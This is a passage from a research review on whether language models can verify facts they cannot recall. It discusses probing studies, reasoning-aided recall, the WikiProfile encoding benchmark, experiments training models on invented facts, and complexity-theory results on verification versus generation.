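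Neither method rules out a general shortcut that works on new questions. The probe in *Inside-Out* might have learned one from its training data, where every right answer was a greedy answer that matched the dataset's wording exactly, and every wrong answer was sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes odd continuations much more likely. A probe could learn from this to prefer clean, standard names, and the true answers that the researchers added at test time all used the dataset's wording. This preference can't fully explain the results, because wrong candidates such as "BMW" are clean names too. But a classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers would show how well such cues alone predict correctness, and Gekhman and colleagues don't report one.

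Text-only classifiers have done well elsewhere. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then predicted which conclusions were correct. Ten simple features of the written answer, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe on the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model. Wrong answers were often sentence fragments, which made them easy to spot. The result may not carry over to short factual answers, and *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that surface features did not explain the success of its probes.

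Controls are more informative when they target a particular shortcut. Villuri and colleagues also trained probes on proposed conclusions with the premises removed. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC was 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion looked on its own. The equivalent control for factual questions would be to show the model "Volvo Buses" without the question.

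A probe could also pick up information that isn't specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. Because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide any model-specific information, the study also examined questions on which two models differed. On those questions, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This supports the idea that hidden states contain some information about a model's own memory of facts, though the study tested predictions about questions, not the ranking of answers.

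Even when a model's hidden states contain some information, the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode properties of a sentence that their task doesn't require. To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it from the hidden states and see whether the output changes, which Gekhman and colleagues did not do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier removal experiments in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered to the task.

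Requiring that the model already use the information would be too strict, because hidden knowledge is supposed to be knowledge that fails to reach the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of trials in which the model had given a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the information as "present but not used". Whether such information counts as knowledge depends on what knowledge requires beyond ranking. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), for example, proposes coherence, uniformity across subjects and use as standards alongside accuracy. *Inside-Out* tests accuracy, and Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check related facts.

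### How much was already in the output

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output probabilities. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" to all of them. A probe tested on unfamiliar argument structures had an AUC of 0.964, while the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.887 without training a probe. This difference always favored "YES", but it was larger for valid conclusions. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores.

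This is a serious objection to studies that compare a probe with a model's stated answers. It is weaker against *Inside-Out*, which measures knowledge only by how candidate answers are ranked, because moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking. The probe still did better than P(True), which ranks the candidates in the same order as the difference between the two verdicts' scores.

But the comparison was not quite fair to P(True), because the probe learned from 2,000 labeled questions while the prompt for P(True) contained no worked examples. Kadavath and colleagues had found P(True) poorly informative without them. Still, examples might not have improved the ranking. When Villuri and colleagues added four, the model's answers became much more accurate, but its AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Ties may also have lowered P(True)'s score, because a pair counts as correct only if the right answer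 scores strictly higher. "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", for example, tied at 0.980. The 40% gap is good evidence that a trained probe can rank factual answers better than three simple output scores, but weaker evidence that no method could get the same ranking from the output.

### Right answers among the likely tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for unexpressed knowledge in the output itself. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which one of the model's $k$ most likely tokens matches the correct answer. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of general facts, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% at $k=1$ and 57.9% at $k=5$. Tao and colleagues conclude that models store much more than they express.

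The matching rule makes these numbers hard to interpret. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Mar" would count for Maria, Mark or Marseille. For the same model, Tao and colleagues report greedy accuracies from 5.1% to 9.8% on DBpedia, depending on how well known the subjects were. Many matching tokens therefore seem not to lead to a correct answer, even at $k=1$. At $k=100$, the score was 90.5% for the best-known subjects and 87.1% for the most obscure, a surprisingly small difference if the measure tracks stored facts.

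Hits@k also doesn't measure whether the right answer ranks above the wrong ones. If a model ranks Seattle first and Olympia fourth as the capital of Washington State, it gets full credit at $k=5$. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, it would lose credit for every wrong city ranked above Olympia.

A simpler experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing. The prompts let models answer "unsure", and the researchers then blocked the tokens for that reply. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the best-known DBpedia subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, though most other models gained much less. A small change in decoding was enough to produce these right answers. The answers that Gemma and the others failed to produce in 1,000 samples are a different problem, because choosing differently among the likely tokens won't help if the right answer isn't one of them.

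### Bringing the answers out

Letting a model write before it answers can make some of these unlikely answers likely. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Half of the questions came from the same dataset as the Volvo question, and few of the others needed more than one step. Reasoning raised coverage for every model, nearly doubling it in some cases. The gain was often larger at 100 samples than at one, so reasoning did more than make already common answers more frequent.

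Part of the benefit didn't depend on what the model wrote. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash's one-try accuracy on the dataset used in *Inside-Out* was 45.7%. It rose to 55.4% when the researchers replaced the model's original reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. A single copy of the phrase helped less. The extra tokens presumably gave the model more computation to find the answer, but on the harder set of questions, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

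Recalling related facts helped as well. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly when it used reasoning to list the kings in order. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its earlier reasoning, except the one that gave away the answer. It again answered correctly, while meaningless text of similar length didn't help. This fits the view of Calderon and colleagues, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, that reasoning mainly helps models reach facts they have already stored, so whether a model can recall a fact depends partly on context. Models can also recall false facts this way. On the harder questions, 41% of answers were correct when every recalled fact was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false.

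Training can improve recall too, but perhaps not for the most obscure facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded a 20-billion-parameter model for answering trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, a much harder set, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant. Neither of these 2026 studies trained a probe, so the answers they recovered may not be the ones a probe would have ranked first.

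## Facts a model recognizes but cannot recall

A model that can't answer a question about a fact may still state the fact correctly when given the source passage, cut off just before the answer. Calderon and Yona used this difference to separate the facts a model has stored from the facts it can recall. In the strongest models they tested, most failures involved facts the models had stored.

### Encoding and knowing

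Calderon and Yona treat a fact as a link between two things, in the order they appear in a text. In Wikipedia's article on Oasis, for example, one such link is between the band and the Boardwalk club, where they played their first gig. A direct question asks for the thing that appears later ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the one that appears earlier ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

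Each model answered each question eight times. The grade $g(q)$ is the share of right answers, leaving out any that were too vague to mark. A model encodes a fact $f$ if its grade is above one half on at least one of two tasks, $E_f$, that resemble its training text. It knows the fact if its grade is above one half on all four of the questions in $Q_f$:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q\in E_f,\ g(q)>0.5\qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q\in Q_f,\ g(q)>0.5$$

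Both encoding tasks show the model the article's text up to the answer. In one, the model finishes the sentence. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished sentence, because models trained for conversation don't always continue a text as expected. The four questions in $Q_f$ come without the article. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question in the article's words and one in everyday language.

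Calderon and Yona refer to a chain of thought as "thinking". They always measured encoding without it, since a model that thinks might work out a missing fact from others. They measured knowing both with and without thinking, which gives five possible profiles for a fact:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
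| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |

The percentages come from WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact has ten questions: the two encoding tasks, the four open questions and a multiple-choice version of each open question. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions, and the researchers dropped any fact for which a web search found more than one possible answer. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million responses.

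GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. When answering without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. Larger models seem to improve more at storing facts than at recalling them. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

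### How much of the difference comes from the definitions

Passing at least one of two tasks is easier than passing all four of four. A model that passed each task independently with a probability of 0.9 would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though all the tasks were equally hard for it. GPT-5's figures without thinking, 95% and 62%, are close to these.

But reversing a question made a significant difference, while changing its wording didn't for any model. For about half of the encoded facts that GPT-5 didn't know without thinking, it failed only the reverse questions. If only direct questions had counted, it would have recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded. So the claim that GPT-5 can't recall a third of the facts depends heavily on counting a fact as unknown when the model can state it in only one direction.

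Recall also failed more often for obscure facts. Calderon and Yona compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the obscure ones, a difference of about 8 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones and 52.9% of the obscure ones, a difference of 25 points. Lack of storage capacity, which researchers have usually blamed for poor performance on obscure facts, therefore looks like a weak explanation for these models and facts.

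The encoding rates are limited evidence about facts from outside Wikipedia. Developers are likely to feature Wikipedia prominently in training data, and Calderon and Yona chose it partly so that even small models would have encoded some of the facts. A model may well not have encoded a fact that appears once on an obscure website.

### Reversed questions

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", a failure known as the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model never learned a link from B to A. Calderon and Yona tested this by comparing open questions with multiple-choice ones, using only facts the model had encoded and with thinking turned off. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.0% on direct questions to 74.0% on reverse ones when the questions were open, but rose from 86.0% to 90.7% when they were multiple-choice. Nine of the 13 models scored higher on the reverse version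 with the options given, and the gap between directions was smaller than on open questions for nearly all of them.

Guessing should raise multiple-choice scores somewhat above recall scores. If GPT-5 chose correctly whenever it could recall the answer and otherwise picked one of the four options at random, it would get 87.3% of the direct multiple-choice questions and 80.5% of the reverse ones right. It actually scored slightly below this baseline on direct questions, so there is no sign that it recognizes direct answers it can't recall. It scored 10 points above the baseline on reverse questions, which is much better evidence of recognition without recall.

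Some of the reverse options were also easy to eliminate. One question asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. If every reverse question had one such option, guessing among the other three would bring GPT-5 to 82.7%, still well below 90.7%.

Calderon and Yona conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall and that models have the association in both directions. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can use the direct link from Oasis to the Boardwalk club to see that this option matches the question, without needing a link from the club to the band. An open question gives the model no band to start from. A person who can translate French words into English but not the reverse would do well on a multiple-choice test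 in either direction for the same reason.

### What thinking recovers

With thinking, GPT-5 recovered 64% of the facts it had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58%. Across the models designed to think before answering, the range was 40–65%. Gemma 3 27B, which thinks only when prompted to, recovered 21%. Thinking recovered far fewer of the facts that models hadn't encoded, about 5–20%.

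Calderon and Yona take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. They acknowledge that a model which hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so the comparison doesn't rule out inference. They favor recall mainly because each question concerns a single fact and shouldn't require a chain of deductions.

Reverse questions may be an exception. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk could list Manchester bands and recall where each one first played. It would then have found the answer by generating candidates and checking them, even though each step was a direct recall. We can't tell from the published scores how often this happened.

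Extra thinking doesn't always help. When Davidson and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4 still produced 45% of the answers on their tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 65% to 64%. These results don't directly contradict those of Calderon and Yona, who compared thinking with no thinking, because low effort may already capture most of the benefit. The two studies also tested different facts. A band's hometown or record label can lead a model to the band's name, but it is hard to think of a related fact that would lead to a stock index's closing value on a particular day.

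The content of the thinking also affects accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues improved it by favoring chains of thought whose factual statements were correct. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt helped four reasoning models answer factual questions, though the gain for GPT-OSS-20B was only a little over 1%. The instruction didn't help them with mathematics, so models may have learned to reason well about mathematics without learning to use reasoning to recall facts.

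### Hidden knowledge and missing context

Calderon and Yona also interpret the hidden knowledge described in the previous section differently. They suggest that facts which seem accessible only through a model's internal states may be encoded facts that the right prompt or context would bring out. Three researchers on their team also worked on *Inside-Out*, so this partly revises their own earlier view.

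Gemma 3 12B is closer in size than GPT-5 to the models in *Inside-Out*. It encoded 64% of the WikiProfile facts but directly recalled only 24%. Small models therefore encode many facts that they can output in one setting but not in another, and researchers can find these facts without a probe.

But Calderon and Yona didn't train probes, and they used different facts and newer models. A direct test would take the questions for which the probe in *Inside-Out* ranked an unsampled answer first, show the same models a passage leading up to each answer, and check whether they complete it with that answer. If Gemma finished a passage about the B58 bus chassis with "Volvo Buses", the lack of context in the original question would explain why it hadn't produced that answer. If it didn't, the probe would have either found something that this kind of prompt misses or relied on a shortcut.

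The two accounts are also compatible. A fact could affect a model's hidden states when the model reads the right answer, and the model could also produce that fact when given the right context. Restoring the context is easier for an experimenter than for someone who wants to know the answer. Calderon and Yona built their encoding tasks from articles that contained the answers, and a user who had the article wouldn't need to ask the model.

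### Training models on invented facts

None of this shows how a model comes to recognize a fact it can't recall, because developers don't disclose what text they train their models on or when. Davidson and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and trained eight open models on them. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, with a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families.

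The researchers trained the models only on the statements. After each pass through the statements, they asked the models open and yes/no questions about the same facts. Because the facts were invented, a model's answers before training show how well it can do without having learned them, a control that real facts rarely allow.

Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. For a while, each model judged candidate answers with accuracy well above chance, but nearly all the answers it generated were wrong. Guessing can't explain this result, because the researchers weighted right and wrong candidates equally. More training closed the gap in most cases, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't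 notice the gap.

It is less certain what the models had learned at this early stage. To check that they weren't just accepting any mention of the new names, Davidson and colleagues asked questions that paired an invented name with a real one, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. But a model that had learned only that "Hoibalbali" and "Blue Striped Axzazari" both belonged to the new material could accept the right pair and reject malaria. A harder test would pair Hoibalbali with a different invented disease. The researchers avoided such pairs because there is no well-defined answer to whether an imaginary drug cures another imaginary disease. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of the early recognition was familiarity with unusual names.

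Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to generate the invented facts. Their accuracy at verifying those facts declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher level, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model that recognizes a fact but can't recall it may therefore be partway through learning it, or may have lost the ability to recall it during later training. A single test of the finished model can't show which happened.

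This may not hold exactly for commercial models. The researchers taught the facts to models that had already finished their main training, and they used short, clear sentences, whereas most facts appear in messier text. They expect the gaps to be larger in practice, but they didn't test this during main training.

### Index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To test commercial models, Davidson and colleagues chose subjects that people write about in different amounts. They asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families for daily closing values of the S&P 500 (a US stock index), final scores of professional basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. Newspapers and websites cover the index most heavily and old lottery draws hardly at all.

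The results followed a similar order to those of the training experiments. For the oldest and least covered facts, models could neither generate nor verify the answers. With more coverage, verification improved first, and generation caught up later. Generation caught up earliest for the stock index and never fully caught up for the lottery. Davidson and colleagues think Song and colleagues may have found no gap on trivia questions because the models had already seen those facts often enough to recall them.

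The wrong candidates were fairly close to the truth. The researchers moved index values by up to 2%, changed basketball scores by up to 10 points and replaced two of the five main lottery numbers. Even so, the average gap nearly disappears after allowing for guessing. The last column below gives the accuracy we would expect if a model judged correctly every fact it could produce and guessed on the rest:

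| Model | Open questions | Yes/no verdicts | Expected from recall and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens in smaller models. Guessing alone would produce this pattern, since a smaller model has more questions left to guess. The smallest model, GPT 5.4 nano, is an exception. It produced no correct answers, and its verdicts were 39% accurate, which is worse than guessing.

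These averages don't rule out a gap in some years, because poor verdicts in other years could offset stronger recognition. GPT 5.4 still had a gap on the basketball games from around 2013, even after allowing for guessing. But the averages do make the training experiments better evidence for recognition without recall than the overall figures for commercial models.

Some verdicts may come from guesses about the prompt rather than from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed one set of old lottery numbers as probably "a fabricated test". In another case, it assumed that a statement in this kind of prompt was likely to match the official record. No model refused a yes/no question, but several often declined open ones. GPT 5.4 nano refused most open questions about the less covered subjects, which Davidson and colleagues think was probably a deliberate choice in its training. Declining an open question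 counts as a failure to generate, so refusals can account for part of a measured gap.

### Accepting the old answer and the new one

In their last training experiment, Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned one cure for a disease, replaced that cure with another in all ten training sentences, and continued training. The models then answered an open question with the new cure and practically never the old one, but they accepted both when asked whether each was correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

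The training sentences never said that the old answer was wrong, and real texts often don't either. An article about a new chief executive may not mention that the previous one has left. Accepting both answers is a mistake only when just one can be true. A disease, for example, can have two cures.

The Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States, provides a test of that kind, because only one song can hold a given rank in a given week. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about false pairings of songs and ranks, using either a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week or a random song from the top ten. For both models, the odds of correctly rejecting the song were about 40% lower when it came from a nearby week than when it was random. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and had faded by five weeks. A model could make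 such errors if it had stored the fact that a song reached number three but not exactly when, rather than two conflicting answers.

Either way, the model recognizes the true answer but can't distinguish it from the alternatives that matter. It would pass any test made up only of true statements, and adding absurd answers wouldn't expose the problem because it would reject them. If it accepts the old answer as often as the new one, the ratio $t/e$ of its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is 1, and its verdicts can't help choose between the two answers.

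After an update, the usual gap is reversed. Models distinguish the current fact from the outdated one when they answer open questions, but not when they judge proposed answers. Davidson and colleagues had the models judge each answer separately, so they might still have favored the new answer if asked to choose directly between the two.

More reasoning can also make a model more willing to accept answers without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium effort, the share of right answers it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, averaged over the index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers. But the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 46% to 57%, so $t/e$ increased only from about 1.5 to 1.6.

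## Why checking can be easier or harder than finding

A model can check an old basketball score only by remembering it or guessing, because the digits don't show whether the score is right. Other answers contain the information that makes them easy to check. One multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051, the example from the first section, but finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime takes 23 divisions.

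### P and NP

P is the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ for numbers with $n$ digits. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need to be given a solution. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives factoring, jigsaws and Sudoku as problems in NP whose solutions may be very hard to find. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, while the fastest known way to factor an $n$-digit number takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that checking the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes takes a split second, while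 finding them is practically impossible.

Mathematical proofs have the same asymmetry. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. Checking a proof is mechanical, but trying every string of 1,000 binary symbols would take $2^{1000}$ checks. Gödel saw that a much faster method would let machines do mathematicians' work on yes/no questions.

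Whether such a method exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is unsolved. Aaronson compares a world where P equals NP to one in which anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Even a proof that P and NP differ, as is usually conjectured, wouldn't show that factoring is hard, because factoring could be easy even if other problems in NP are hard.

The conjecture also concerns worst cases. If P and NP differ, some problems in NP have no efficient method that works on every instance, but many instances may still be easy. For example, anyone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can factor it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) and skip the 23 divisions. So we couldn't infer from P ≠ NP how much harder it is to solve a typical exam question than to check the answer.

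### Judging an answer by its look

An efficient check helps only if the verifier carries it out. A language model checking a proposed factorization of 8,051 can multiply 83 by 97 in its chain of thought, but if it must reply with one word, it has to compute the verdict in a fixed number of layers. The verdict may then depend on how the answer looks. The wrong answer 87 × 93 looks plausible because its product, 8,091, is close to 8,051 and also ends in 1. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their trained verifiers relied on coarse cues of this sort.

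In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmarks that use language models as graders may sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as correct. They also give an example of how much depends on carrying out the steps. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate tries. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spelled out the word, though without one E in the passage the paper prints, and correctly counted one D. The task is difficult partly because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters.

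Checking someone else's count means counting the letters again, so P and NP give no reason to expect a gap on this task.

### Answers that are easier to produce than to check

Checking can be harder than finding, as when the task is to produce a number with exactly two prime factors. A generator can multiply two large primes. Someone who sees only the product can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to confirm that it has two prime factors rather than three or four. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97, while the similar-looking 8,091 is 3 × 3 × 29 × 31.

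The generator has an advantage here because it knows how it made the number. If it also provides the two primes, checking becomes easy again, because the verifier can test that each is prime and multiply them. Without the primes, a verifier can't improve on a generator that is already right every time, so the filtering gap of Song and colleagues can't be positive.

For some properties, the generator may be unable to give the verifier short evidence that its answer is correct. One harmful input is enough to show that a program is unsafe, because anyone can run the program on it. Showing by testing alone that a program is safe would require running it on every possible input, and a program that reads two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ of them, far too many to test.

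A proof can sometimes cover every input at once, such as a proof that a program with no loops or recursive calls always halts. But no single set of mechanical rules can prove every safe program safe. If one could, a computer could search for a proof of safety and for a harmful input at the same time, and one search would eventually succeed. We could then decide whether any given program is safe. This would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, because we could build a program that does harm only if another one stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can solve the halting problem.

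*LLM verification* (2025) lists checking that code fulfills its specification as hard, unlike checking that it passes a specific test. It suggests having language models write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The generator then has more work, because it must find a program that it can also prove correct.

### Generation errors and classification errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's generation error is at least about twice its error in telling valid from invalid text. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set $\mathcal V$ and a set $\mathcal E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. The generation error, $\mathrm{err}$, is the probability that the model produces a text in $\mathcal E$.

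Half the items in their classification test come from $p$, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. The model counts as accepting a text if its probability of generating that text is above $1/|\mathcal E|$, and otherwise as rejecting it. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the resulting share of mistakes (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"), then

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|\hat p(\mathcal A)-p(\mathcal A)|$$

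where $\mathcal A$ is the set of texts the model accepts. The first correction is small when there are many more wrong texts than right ones. The second, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: how far the model's chance of generating an accepted text differs from the share of training text that it accepts. When the model answers questions, the first correction becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The cut-off is then 1 divided by that smallest number.

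The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. Each error that the model accepts adds $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ to the classification error. The model accepts an error only if it generates that error with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so each accepted error adds more than twice as much to the generation error.

Suppose 10% of the training text falls at or below the cut-off, so the model rejects these valid texts, which adds 5 points to the classification error. If $\delta=0$, the model also generates texts at or below the cut-off 10% of the time. At most $|\mathcal V|$ of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so valid texts make up at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of the model's output, and the rest of that 10% is errors.

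Suppose a model always gives the correct birthday for half of all people and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the rest. It generates a wrong date 49.9% of the time. In the classification test, it makes no mistakes on the first half. For the rest, it rejects every date because 1/365 is below the cut-off of 1/364, and this is right half the time. Its classification error is 25%, so the theorem gives a minimum generation error of 49.7%. The factor of two comes only from the benefit of guessing on a balanced yes/no test, so it isn't evidence that models recognize answers they can't produce.

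The theorem gives a minimum for generation errors but no useful maximum. If a model gives someone's true birthday half the time and one particular wrong date the other half, its generation error is 50%. It accepts both dates and correctly rejects the other 363, so it misclassifies only about 0.14% of the test items. The gap is large because random wrong dates are easy to reject, but the cut-off doesn't distinguish between the two dates the model produces.

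For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from how often facts appear in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% wrong. The share of facts seen once estimates how often a new question will be about a fact the model has never seen, and on those facts its classifier does no better than chance. One of the correction terms is $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

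All these results assume that $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can change this. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but only because it is badly calibrated. The theorem also doesn't cover the verdict a model gives when asked separately whether an answer is correct, which could be better or worse than its generation probabilities.

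A program can generate products of two primes without error by multiplying random primes, but nobody has a fast test for recognizing such products. The program's probability of producing a given number would identify them perfectly, but computing that probability requires the number's factors. If a language model writes numbers directly, anyone can compute its probability for a number by multiplying the token probabilities. Such a model would therefore provide a fast test if it covered the full range of these products without errors. A model that first writes the two primes in a chain of thought can generate the products without providing such a test.

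### Generating without identifying

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a setting where an algorithm can learn to produce correct answers without learning what makes them correct. An adversary and an algorithm have the same list of possible languages, which may be infinitely long. Each language is an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language, $K$, and reveals its strings one by one so that each appears eventually. After each string, the algorithm must produce a string from $K$ that the adversary hasn't yet revealed.

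The algorithm can test whether a string belongs to any particular language on the list, but it isn't given the identity of $K$ and gets no feedback on its answers. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

Naming $K$ is harder. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that no algorithm can do this for every list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of evenly spaced sets of integers, some with a starting point and some extending in both directions. Suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "all integers from 0 up". The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward until the algorithm guesses "all integers from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the algorithm ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary keeps counting upward, and the algorithm never settles on the right set. If it makes the expected guess every time, $K$ is all the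 integers, and the algorithm has been wrong infinitely often.

Generating from these sets is easy. After seeing 5 and 8, the algorithm can produce 11, 14 and 17, because every set on the list that contains 5 and 8 contains those numbers too.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every such list. A generator that uses the first language on the list that fits the strings so far fails if that language contains all of $K$ and other strings as well, because nothing the adversary reveals will rule it out. Their algorithm instead looks for what they call critical languages, which fit the strings so far and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits.

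If an earlier language doesn't contain all of $K$, the adversary eventually reveals a string that rules it out. After finitely many steps, $K$ is therefore critical and stays so. Any critical language later on the list must lie inside $K$. At step $t$, the algorithm generates from the last critical language among the first $t$, which from some point on is either $K$ or part of $K$. It never needs to know which. (To avoid comparing infinite sets, the full algorithm compares larger and larger finite portions of them.)

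An algorithm can therefore generate correctly without being able to judge other candidates. After seeing 5 and 8, it can safely produce 11, but no verifier could tell from those two numbers whether 6 belongs to $K$. Generating is easier here because the algorithm can choose an answer it is sure of, whereas a verifier must judge any candidate it is given.

The drawback is that the generator may use only a small part of $K$, a problem that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines. Its extreme example is a model that writes only "I am a language model", which is never wrong but hardly useful. This also explains why the two theorems seem to conflict on whether generating is harder. Kalai and colleagues assume a calibrated model, which can't limit itself to a few safe answers, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan require only that the answers be new and correct. Their result also sets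 no limit on how many examples the algorithm needs, so it doesn't predict how a trained language model will perform.

### The dispute over evaluation and generation

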